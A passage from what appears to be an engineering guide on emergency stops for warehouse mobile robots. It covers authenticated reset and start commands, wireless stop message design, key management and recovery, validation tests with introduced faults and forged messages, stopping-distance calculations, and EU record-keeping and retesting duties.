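A person has to reset the robot on site, as described in "Resetting and restarting after a stop". Cryptography adds a check that this person has permission, and ensures that the permission is valid only for this stop.

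After disengaging the button, the technician holds a card against a reader on the robot's body. The safety controller sends the card a short request, the card signs it with a stored private key, and the controller checks the signature. The technician then has 30 seconds to press and release the reset control. Each part of the request prevents a particular mistake or attack.

| Part of the request | Example | What could happen without it |
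|---|---|---|
| Action | "Reset" | An attacker passes off a signature for another purpose as a reset |
| Robot's identity | Robot 14 | An approval for robot 14 frees robot 41, which has someone under it |
| Number of the stop | 2,317 | An approval for the last stop also ends the next one |
| Random number | A new 128-bit value | A recording works again if the robot's stop count ever goes back |
| Expiry | 30 seconds | The technician is called away, and a passer-by presses reset ten minutes later |

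The stop number matters most when events overlap. For example, a picker on the far side might notice a trapped hand and press another button just after the technician has presented the card. The stop number then rises to 2,318 and the approval for stop 2,317 lapses, so the technician has to start again, and by then knows there is a new emergency.

The robot measures the 30 seconds on its own clock, starting when it sends the request. This avoids the need to synchronise clocks, and an attacker cannot extend the time by sending the robot a false date.

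The supervisor's start command works the same way but expires after perhaps two seconds, because the view on the screen soon goes out of date. Here too, the signature must cover the stop number, or an attacker could take a start command from before the stop and replace the old number with the current one.

Releasing an emergency stop needs more protection than triggering one. The hand-held unit for Athena, the rescue robot with three radio links, has one button for the emergency stop and another that releases it by radio. Fabian and colleagues describe no authentication for either. That may be acceptable for supervised experiments, but in a warehouse a forged release could restore power to the motors while somebody was touching the tracks.

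### Encryption and safety in one wireless emergency stop

The roaming emergency stop that Beuster and colleagues built in 2024 is a worked example of these layers. It runs on IO-Link Wireless, whose specification contained no security measures when Doebbert and colleagues examined it in 2022. The team added a safety protocol, encryption and a MAC. A message from the emergency stop has up to 28 bytes:

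- up to 18 bytes of safety data, such as the button's state
- 1 byte for the address
- 1 byte that includes a 5-bit counter
- a 4-byte checksum over everything so far
- a 4-byte tag that also covers the checksum

The checksum detects random errors and the tag detects manipulation. The device inverts every bit of the address and counter in the messages it sends, which would let the base station recognise an echo of its own message.

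The 5-bit counter has only 32 values. If it advanced once every 5 ms radio cycle, it would repeat every 160 ms. The counter helps detect a lost message but repeats much too soon to prevent replay, so a designer who copies the layout should include a longer number when calculating the tag.

The design also allows a message to carry data that neither the checksum nor the tag covers. This data could include a battery reading, but the robot must never use any of it to make decisions about movement.

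Encryption complicates the safety calculation, which usually assumes that interference corrupts a few separate bits. With some ciphers, one wrong bit in transit turns a whole block into random bits after decryption. Doebbert and colleagues warn that the safety protocol may then no longer reach the safety integrity level calculated for it. The calculation for the 2024 emergency stop avoids this problem by using the worst case, in which every bit has a 50% chance of being wrong. Stop signals need little secrecy, so the example robot can send heartbeats unencrypted and encrypt only the messages that carry new keys.

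In 2026, Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl measured the overhead of such protection along a whole chain, from a wireless device through a gateway to an industrial controller. They matched their security settings to the levels in the draft of EN 50742. On the radio link, the tag raised the average delay from 1.50 to 1.86 ms. The longer messages were a much greater problem because they reduced the number of devices a base station could serve. Each track, one of up to five parallel channels of a base station, could serve eight devices without a safety layer, four with one, and two once each message also carried a tag. A five-track base station would serve ten devices with both the safety layer and the tag, instead of forty with neither, which could mean buying three more base stations for the same area.

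For the link from the gateway to the controller, the team compared networks over 10,000 cycles per setting, here with full encryption.

| Network | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet cable | 4 ms | 10 ms |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 5 ms | 77 ms |
| Private 5G | 31 ms | 59 ms |

Beuster and colleagues prefer 5G for safety functions because its longest delays are shorter, which permits a tighter time limit. All three networks would have passed with a limit of 300 ms. The team measured in an office with other Wi-Fi networks nearby and left tests with heavy traffic and multiple devices to later work. If each cycle lasted 50 ms, the device's sampling interval, the 10,000 cycles covered just over eight minutes, too short to reveal a gap that occurs once a day.

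### Pairing and storing keys

Even a strong authentication tag can't protect commands if an attacker can get the key, which is often easiest to steal during pairing, when a new hand-held unit and a robot agree on it. IO-Link Wireless sends pairing messages without encryption or authentication, and the devices share no secret beforehand. Doebbert and colleagues suggest exchanging the key by near-field communication (NFC), a radio link with a range of a few centimetres, although this requires extra hardware.

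To pair a new unit with the example robot, a technician presents a card and then holds the unit against the robot's body. The robot must be stationary with its motor power off. The robot then generates a new random key for the unit and shows the unit's number on its display. Pairing a unit with ten robots requires ten touches, which takes a few minutes and also gives the technician a chance to test the stop on each robot.

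Both devices should keep the key in a chip that can calculate tags but never outputs the key. The planning computer must have no access to it, because an intruder on that computer could otherwise forge heartbeats. Doebbert and colleagues also recommend tamper detection and secure boot, in which a device runs only software with a valid signature.

Passwords need the same care as keys. Zhu and colleagues report that the transport robot whose obstacle stop researchers disabled had a Wi-Fi hotspot with a default password. Nothing separated that network from the safety controller, which also had its default password, so the researchers could download the safety program, change it and load it back. Authenticated heartbeats would not have helped, because an attacker who can rewrite the program can remove the heartbeat check.

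Keys also need replacing, for example when a unit comes back from repair. The robot and the unit should agree on the new key while the robot stands still, test it, and only then delete the old one, so that they still share a key if the battery fails halfway through. If they end up with different keys anyway, the tags no longer match and the robot stays stopped until someone pairs the devices again.

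### Lost units, absent servers and former employees

If the shift leader loses a hand-held unit outside the building, the robots assigned to it stop when they lose its signal. A technician then deletes the unit's key from each robot and pairs a spare. If a thief brings the unit back into range before the key is deleted, it can stop robots and also send the "not pressed" heartbeats that let them run. A robot that was switched off during the deletion still accepts the missing unit's messages, so no robot should be able to start work until it has fetched the current list of withdrawn devices. A stolen wireless pendant is more dangerous because it can move the arm, though only after someone has selected manual mode at the robot.

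The site needs a way to grant people permission and take it away. Rebolo and colleagues separate who someone is from what they may do. A central authority signs a certificate that links a public key to a particular device. A separate signed credential states which operations that device may carry out, on which other device, and until when. In the warehouse, a technician's card could carry a certificate valid for two years and a credential, valid for 12 hours, to reset robots 1 to 40.

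The robot can check both signatures without contacting a server, because it stores the issuers' public keys. If the server fails at noon, technicians who collected their credentials at six in the morning can still reset robots until six in the evening. Heartbeats continue, since they depend only on keys in the robot and the hand-held unit, and the stop buttons on the robot's body need no keys. If the outage lasts into the night shift, technicians who arrive then cannot reset robots through the normal route. This is inconvenient but safe, and longer-lasting credentials would reduce the inconvenience.

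Credentials that last longer also give a dismissed employee access for longer. The site can publish a list of withdrawn credentials, but a robot without a connection will not receive it, and Rebolo and colleagues expect an attacker to delay such lists deliberately. The expiry time therefore limits how long a card can work after its owner loses the job. If cards last 12 hours, a technician dismissed at seven in the morning could still reset a robot that afternoon if they were in the building with the card. Collecting the card as the technician leaves removes most of this risk. An access code shared by several people is worse, because the site has to change it on every robot whenever one of those people leaves.

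### When every key is lost

A robot can lose all its keys at once, for instance when a technician replaces a broken safety controller. The site may also have to discard every key because an intruder has copied them. The robot then accepts no heartbeat, reset or start command. Nobody can send it new keys over the network because it cannot authenticate the sender, so the only remaining basis for trusting someone is that they are physically at the robot.

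Doors, locks and colleagues already control who can get to the robot. The designer can use this to restore authority in a fixed sequence:

1. A technician opens the lockable isolator, which cuts the supply to the motors, brakes and arm but leaves the safety controller on.
2. The technician unlocks a cover with a mechanical key and holds down a recessed button for ten seconds.
3. The safety controller erases all remaining keys and credentials, and displays a recovery number that has risen by one.
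4. Within five minutes, the technician transfers the public keys of the site's issuers from a sealed recovery card by direct contact. A second person compares the code on the robot's display with the one printed on the card and confirms it with a separate button.
5. The technician pairs the hand-held units, closes the isolator, tests every stop and performs an ordinary reset. Someone then gives a separate start command.

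Anyone who can open the cover and bring an accomplice could misuse this procedure, so the design limits what they would gain and makes the attempt easy to notice:

- The button has no equivalent on the network, so an intruder in another country cannot press it.
- Recovery never reveals an old key, so it does not help anyone to attack other robots.
- It does not change the speed limit, the scanner fields or the software, and the manufacturer's signature remains necessary for updates.
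- The motors have no power while the robot has no keys.
- The recovery number cannot go down. The fleet computer compares it with the maintenance log and alerts the supervisor to any difference.

A determined insider could still use the recovery procedure to take over one robot, or to put it out of service by erasing its keys. The same person could also disable the robot by cutting its cables, but the recovery procedure leaves a record.

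At five minutes per robot, the procedure takes two people 3 hours and 20 minutes for the whole fleet of forty. Restoring the robots remotely with a master password held by the manufacturer would be faster, but if the password leaked, an attacker could also use it remotely, on every robot the manufacturer had sold. Storing the issuers' private keys offline, with a copy in a second safe, makes it less likely that the site will have to recover the whole fleet by hand.

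## Testing the stop, the reset and the command link

The assessor must check that the finished robot matches its design. Some dangerous faults are too rare to appear in a few weeks of trials, so the assessor reviews the documents before testing the robot.

### Analysis first, then tests with faults

Validation checks that each safety function meets its specification, including its circuit structure and performance level (PL). The 2012 edition of ISO 13849-2 explains how to do this through analysis and testing, but ISO has since moved the procedure to clause 10 of ISO 13849-1:2023. A draft of the next edition of ISO 13849-2 keeps the supporting lists of safety principles, well-tried components and faults that a designer may exclude. It adds guidance on transmission errors and on soft errors, in which a bit in memory flips without lasting damage.

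Voting on the draft closed on 2 May 2026, and IBF Solutions' *The new prEN ISO 13849-2* notes that the draft's contents are not final. For now, an assessor can follow clause 10, take the lists from the 2012 edition and record both dates. Annex E of the 2012 edition also has a worked example of validating a system's behaviour under faults, which the draft omits.

Passing clause 10 does not by itself establish legal compliance, because the correspondence table in the European edition of Part 1 (ISO, 2023) covers the law's section on emergency stops only as far as the specification of the function.

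The validation follows a written plan, and according to TÜV Rheinland, someone independent of the control system's designer should carry it out. That wording allows a colleague from another team to do it.

The analysis covers the circuit diagrams, programs and component data, and lists what could go wrong with each part. Under the draft, a designer who excludes a fault must justify and document the decision. For example, a designer might exclude a short circuit between the stop button's two circuits because each runs in its own protected cable. If the assessor opens the cover and finds both in one cable, the short circuit goes back on the list of faults to test.

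If the manufacturer has already validated a safety controller, its internal design does not need to be validated again, but its settings do because they are specific to this robot. One wrong setting might cause the controller to read the two button circuits as a single signal and fail to detect when they disagree.

Testing is necessary wherever the analysis is inconclusive. TechOverflow's *ISO 13849 validation* (2026), an engineer's blog post, points out that the standard gives no specific guidelines for deciding when that is the case, and recommends at least some physical testing because analysis misses certain cabling faults. Suppose an electrician has connected both circuits to the same contact. The robot will stop each time someone presses the stop button until that contact welds shut, and then it will not stop at all. A tester will find the mistake only by disconnecting the circuits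 one at a time.

| Fault that the assessor introduces | Pass |
|---|---|
| Disconnect one of the button's two circuits | The robot stops and reports a fault |
| Bridge one circuit, then press the button | The other circuit stops the robot, and the controller reports the disagreement |
| Unclip the contact block from the back of the button | The robot stops |
| Make a motor drive ignore the command to brake | The spring brakes stop the robot within 1.35 m at full load |
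| Cover the scanner's window | The robot stops and stays stopped |

The first round of tests is safest with the robot's wheels off the floor. The assessor then repeats the braking fault test at full speed in an area without people.

### Stopping distances at full load

Testing starts with the buttons on the robot's body, because the testers depend on them if a later test goes wrong. After a few stops at walking pace, the assessor loads the robot with the full 60 kg and drives it at 1.5 m/s. With that load it needs 0.90 m to brake (see "Designing the emergency stop"). The stopping-distance limits differ only in how far the robot travels before the brakes act.

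| How the stop starts | Before braking | Limit for the whole stop |
|---|---|---|
| Button on the robot | 0.15 m | 1.05 m |
| Braking fault, which the controller detects after 0.2 s | 0.45 m | 1.35 m |
| Hand-held unit or aisle button, with the link lost at the moment of the press | 0.60 m | 1.50 m |
| Loss of the supervisor's link | 1.65 m | 2.55 m |

A timer set to 320 ms instead of 300 ms adds 3 cm to the third limit. When the radio link is working, a press on the hand-held unit should stop the robot in little more than 1.05 m. If it takes close to 1.50 m, the "pressed" messages are probably not getting through and the robot is stopping only because its timer has run out.

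An assessor cannot reliably press the button on a moving robot at an exact point in its path, but can wire in a switch that opens the button's circuit when the robot crosses a line on the floor. The assessor can test the real button in separate, slower runs. A 10 ms timing error changes the measured stopping distance by 1.5 cm, so a result of 1.04 m is too close to the limit to pass.

A full load also increases the distance at which the scanner must detect a person. The loaded robot takes 1.3 seconds to stop, including the delay, and a person walking towards it covers 2.08 m in that time. The scanner therefore has to detect the person 3.13 m away, plus allowances, compared with 2.66 m for the empty robot. An assessor who tested only an empty robot could approve a detection field that is 47 cm too short.

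Ramps need their own speed limit because gravity weakens braking downhill. On a 5% downhill slope, the loaded robot decelerates at 0.76 m/s² instead of 1.25 m/s² and travels 1.63 m after someone presses the stop button on the robot. If the instructions allow such a ramp, the safety controller can limit the speed there to 1.1 m/s, which brings the stopping distance back below 1.05 m. The assessor should also repeat the level test with hot brakes, a low battery and the most slippery floor that the instructions permit.

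### Modes, crashes and lost links

| Test | Pass |
|---|---|
| Press the stop in automatic and manual mode, while charging, and while the planning computer restarts | Every hazardous movement stops, and no mode delays the stop |
| Freeze the planning software at full speed, then press the stop | 1.05 m |
| Make the planning software demand full speed throughout the stop | 1.05 m, and the robot stays still |
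| Remove the hand-held unit's battery | 1.50 m |
| Deliver every heartbeat two seconds late | 1.50 m from the start of the delay |
| Jam the radio, then end the jamming while the robot is braking | 1.50 m, and the robot does not set off again |
| Cut the network halfway through a change of settings | The robot keeps all the old settings or stays stopped |

Freezing a program is a harder test than ending it, because a frozen program can leave its last speed command in place. Deliberate jamming is illegal in many countries, so jamming tests should be run in a shielded room or over a cable with an attenuator.

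None of these tests measures how often a robot will stop without a reason. To estimate that, the site needs to log the gaps between heartbeats during at least a week of ordinary work, with full racks and all forty robots running.

### Reset and restart

| Test | Pass |
|---|---|
| Tape the reset control down, press and disengage the emergency stop, then present the technician's card | The robot stays stopped, and removing the tape resets nothing |
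| Press two emergency stop buttons and disengage only one | The robot stays stopped |
| Try to reset from the supervisor's screen, the pendant, the hand-held unit and the fleet computer | None of them works |
| Press start during the stop, then reset | The robot does not move |
| Turn the power off and on during a bumper stop | The stop remains |
| Roll the robot back 40 cm by hand, then restore the power and reset | The robot stays where it is |
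| Put a dummy in the scanner field, reset, then press start | The robot does not move |
| Hide a dummy beside, behind or under the robot | The technician finds it before every reset |

The first test includes removing the tape as a separate step because the controller accepts a reset when the control is released. A jammed control that springs back could therefore end the stop, so the controller should accept a reset only if the press and release both come after the card.

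The assessor should also test switches unrelated to the reset. In one of the typical robot accidents listed by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, a worker accidentally tripped the power switch while a colleague was servicing an assembly robot, and the robot's arm struck the colleague's hand.

The hidden dummy tests the instructions and the technician, because no sensor on the example robot can detect a person under its base. Someone other than the technician should place the dummy, and some trials should omit it, so that the technician cannot guess.

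### False commands and withdrawn permission

These tests follow the table in "Which commands must be authenticated". The assessor needs a transmitter that can record, change and resend messages.

| Test | Pass |
|---|---|
| Replay a "not pressed" heartbeat from an hour ago while blocking the genuine ones | 1.50 m from the last genuine heartbeat |
| Change one field of a heartbeat at a time, with a corrected checksum | The same |
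| Send robot 41 a heartbeat or reset approval meant for robot 14 | Robot 41 ignores it |
| Send a signed start command from before the latest stop | The robot stays stopped |
| Complete a reset 31 seconds after the controller's request | The robot stays stopped |
| Enter five wrong passwords at the supervisor's desk, then press stop | The robot stops |
| Send 1,000 forged messages a second and press the hand-held stop | 1.50 m |

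The second test needs a corrected checksum. Otherwise the robot would reject the message for its bad checksum, and the test wouldn't show whether the robot checks the authentication tag. The assessor also has to send genuine commands between the false ones, because a robot with a failed receiver ignores every command and would otherwise pass most of the tests.

In the last group of tests, testers choose random moments to withdraw the robot's permission to continue, as Gill-Lakhowal recommends, and compare the robot's response with the approved exit for that phase of the task. Purely random timing can miss short phases. If the whole task takes 60 seconds and the robot spends two of them pulling back its arm, a random moment falls in that phase once in 30 trials on average, and it takes 89 trials to have a 95% chance of testing it at least once.

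The assessor can instead choose 20 random moments within each of the six phases, for 120 trials, and add some at the boundaries between phases. The robot passes if it completes the right exit within its time limit. The delay before the withdrawal reaches the motors needs its own limit. Half a second would be reasonable, since a driving robot covers 75 cm in that time.

### How many trials are enough

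Suppose a stop fails with probability p each time, independently of the other times. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
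| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even these limits are valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand stops on one dry floor in one afternoon don't test how the robot stops on a wet floor or with brakes that have worn for two years.

If one of a thousand trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 0.47%. The assessor should find the cause, have it corrected and start the count again, rather than run another 600 trials, which would bring the bound back to 0.3% if none failed.

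PL d requires fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Showing this with 95% confidence through testing alone would take three million hours without a failure. One robot working 5,000 hours a year would need 600 years, and a fleet of forty would need 15. Designers therefore determine the PL from component data and the structure of the circuit, then use tests to confirm that both are as they assumed.

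IEEE's *Safety of Machinery Does ISO 13849 1 2023 work for you* (2023), a presentation on the standard, explains that the mean time to dangerous failure can be calculated from a component's lifetime in cycles. Suppose a manufacturer finds that 10% of its stop buttons have failed dangerously after 100,000 presses. At 300 presses a year, the mean time is 100,000/(0.1 × 300), or about 3,300 years, which corresponds to 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour.

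Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the control system detects:

DC = λ(detected dangerous) / λ(all dangerous)

Suppose the robot's drives and brakes have 6 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, and the deceleration monitoring detects 90% of them in time for the remaining brakes to stop the robot. That leaves about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the figure that put the whole emergency stop within PL d. If tests with introduced faults show that the monitoring detects only 80%, the remaining rate doubles to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the function drops to PL c. Testing a few dozen well-chosen faults can therefore reveal more about the PL than testing thousands of ordinary stops.

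The calculation must also account for causes that disable both circuits at once, such as water in a shared connector, and for design errors shared by every robot in the fleet. Learned models are the hardest case. TÜV Rheinland notes that ISO 13849-1 permits artificial intelligence in safety-related controls but adds no requirements for it. A model has no wear data, and a designer who relied on testing alone would need the three million hours of tests.

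### Whether people find and use the stop

In 1981 a robot arm killed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, after he climbed over its safety fence. Opening the fence would have cut the power. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026), his colleagues did not know this and could not help him until someone powered the robot down. The stop could have passed every electrical test, because those tests don't check whether workers know how to trigger it.

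A trial with people is therefore worthwhile. The assessor asks someone who has never seen the robot, such as a visiting lorry driver or a new picker, to stand in the aisle. The assessor then stages an emergency with a dummy at low speed and times how long the person takes to press a stop button. Each person can take part only once, because after that they know where the buttons are. If 59 people take part and all succeed, the share of similar people who would fail is probably below 5%.

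No rule sets a pass time for this trial. But at top speed the robot travels 1.5 m during each second of searching, so the results can show whether a button needs to move or a sign needs to be larger.

Published experiments cover only part of the time it takes to stop a robot. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, measured how fast twelve men aged 21 to 30 moved a hand to the stop button when an industrial robot moved erratically. The experiment covered ten button positions on the pendant and two button sizes, with three stops for each combination. Average times ranged from 0.110 seconds for a one-inch button on the front to 0.169 seconds for a half-inch button on the left side.

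The difference of 0.059 seconds is statistically clear but small in practice, since an arm in manual mode moves 1.5 cm in that time. The men had practised twenty stops, expected malfunctions, and started the timer themselves by lifting their fingers, so the results leave out the time they took to notice the danger. Collins's advice to put a large button on the same face as the other keys is easy to follow, but an assessor should not use his times as human reaction times.

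*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved only medical care or at most seven days off work. Claims fell by 51% over the period, but nobody can calculate the risk per robot without a count of the robots in use. In one case, a worker reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand. The assessor should check that a person can reach every stop on the example robot without putting any part of the body in front of a wheel or under the base.

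*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) covers more serious cases, 77 accidents reported to the US authorities from 2015 to 2022. Mobile robots caused 23 of these accidents, which led to 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. Scanner tests should therefore include a leg-sized cylinder, placed both in front of the robot and beside it as it turns.

These records provide little evidence of how well emergency stops work. The Ohio narratives are one to three sentences long, and people who press the stop button in time usually have no injury to report. A site can collect this evidence itself by recording every real press of the button, what prompted it and how far the robot then travelled.

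### How often people bypass safeguards

A safeguard may be bypassed after it has passed its tests. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey of 839 people in Germany, most of them occupational safety professionals, conducted between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that 27.2% of machines had bypassed safeguards, 17.2% for certain tasks and 10% permanently. Of the respondents, 25.7% knew of an accident that had resulted from a bypass.

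These are rough estimates from people who chose to answer, and they do not show a clear improvement since 2006. A German report from that year, summarised by DGUV, put the share at 37% or more of stationary industrial machines. That study came from the metalworking industry, so it is better compared with the newer estimate for wood and metal companies, which is 39.6%.

The reasons are more useful to an assessor than the totals. Respondents most often named troubleshooting and clearing faults (63.3%), followed by set-up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). For the example robot, the relevant fault is a jammed carton. The assessor should watch a technician clear one according to the instructions, then ask how the night shift actually does it. If the approved method takes four minutes and taping over the scanner takes ten seconds, the robot needs a better procedure for clearing jams.

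Respondents also reported more bypassing where superiors tolerated it, estimating that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. One in five respondents had seen a manufacturer's own staff bypass a safeguard, often during installation or commissioning. An assessor who disables the scanner for a test should therefore record this in writing and have someone else confirm afterwards that the scanner works again.

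### What the robot has to record

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires several records, mainly in sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of Annex III.

| Record | How long |
|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of the safety software uploaded after the sale | Five years after the upload |
| Safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, on machines with self-evolving behaviour | One year after collection |
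| Evidence of any intervention in the software or change to its configuration, legitimate or not | No period given |
| The installed software that the machine needs to operate safely | Available at all times, in an easily accessible form |

Each upload starts a new five-year period. The record of an upload made ten years after the sale must therefore be kept until year fifteen. The robot may not last that long, so the manufacturer should copy the log elsewhere before anyone scraps the robot.

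The one-year duty can involve much more data. If a learned model made ten safety decisions a second for 5,000 hours a year, it would make 180 million decisions, or 18 gigabytes of data at 100 bytes each. A fixed program runs the example robot's safety functions, so the duty arguably does not apply to it.

The five-year and one-year logs serve only to demonstrate conformity, so keeping a separate maintenance log avoids any dispute about whether the site may use the data to investigate an accident.

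The assessor also needs to test the logs by installing a new software version, changing one scanner setting, connecting a laptop to the service port and trying to change a setting without permission. Each action should appear in the logs with the time, the device or person responsible, and the old and new values. Cutting the power while the robot is writing an entry should not damage earlier entries.

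### Periodic checks and retesting

Section 1.3.2 of Annex III, on parts that could break, requires the instructions to give the type and frequency of inspections needed for safety, but sets no interval. The designer can calculate one for the stop. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ and a test every T hours reveals them, the stop is out of order for an average fraction λT/2 of the time. With λ at the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the results are as follows.

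| Time between tests | Chance that the stop fails when someone needs it |
|---|---|
| 8 hours (one shift) | 1 in 250,000 |
| 100 hours (about a week) | 1 in 20,000 |
| 5,000 hours (one year) | 1 in 400 |

A weekly test of each robot is a good compromise. Testing eight of the forty robots every working day takes about seven minutes, at 53 seconds for each reset and restart. The technician should use a different button each time and test the hand-held units too.

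Pressing the stop button while the robot moves slowly does not reveal worn brakes, so the robot should also record its deceleration at every ordinary stop and alert the technician if the deceleration decreases. Measuring a stop from full speed every few months can confirm the trend.

Software updates will make retesting routine. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Finds Its Next Frontier in 5 Million Factory Robots* reports that from December 2027 makers of connected products sold in the EU, including robots, must supply free security updates, generally for at least five years. Monthly updates would total 60 over five years. Manufacturers will not repeat the whole test list 60 times, so they should decide in advance which changes require which tests.

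| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Planning software or a new learned model | Crashes, attempts to exceed the fixed limits, and withdrawn permission in every phase |
| Safety controller's program | The whole list |
| A scanner setting | Every test that involves the scanner |
| Radio software, access points or the layout of the racks | Lost, delayed and jammed links, and the log of gaps |
| Brakes, tyres, floor surface or a heavier load | Stopping distances and the scanner field |
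| A new hand-held unit | One stop on each robot that it serves |

The first row can be short only because the planning computer is separate from the safety controller. If the planning software could write to the controller, every new model would require every test on the list.

After an update, the site can run the required tests on one robot, then confirm on the other 39 that the same version is installed and that the stop works. This is enough for software, because the copies are identical, but not for brakes, which wear differently on each robot.

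Some changes require more than retesting. The Regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. A planned security update does not qualify. But if the warehouse raised the top speed to 2 m/s and had to add a longer-range scanner and rewrite the safety program to match, the change would probably qualify. The warehouse would then take on the manufacturer's legal obligations for the modified robot.
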